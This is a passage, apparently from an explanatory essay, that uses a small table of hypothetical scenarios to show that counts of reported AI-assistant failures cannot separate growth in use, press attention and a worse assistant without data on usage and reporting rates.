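| Second year, much more use | 40 million | 1 in 2,000 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Second year, more use and more press interest | 20 million | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| Second year, a worse assistant | 10 million | 1 in 500 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |

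In the first two of these stories, the assistant's failure rate halved while reports about it doubled. A developer could fairly boast about the lower rate in both. But in the story where use quadrupled, twice as many people suffered a failure as before, and a regulator would be right to worry. In the story where press interest doubled instead, the number of failures did not change.

Usage figures would distinguish the three stories here, because I gave each a different number of uses. With real products, we also don't know what share of failures people report. Estimating it would require checking a random sample of sessions, including those nobody complained about.
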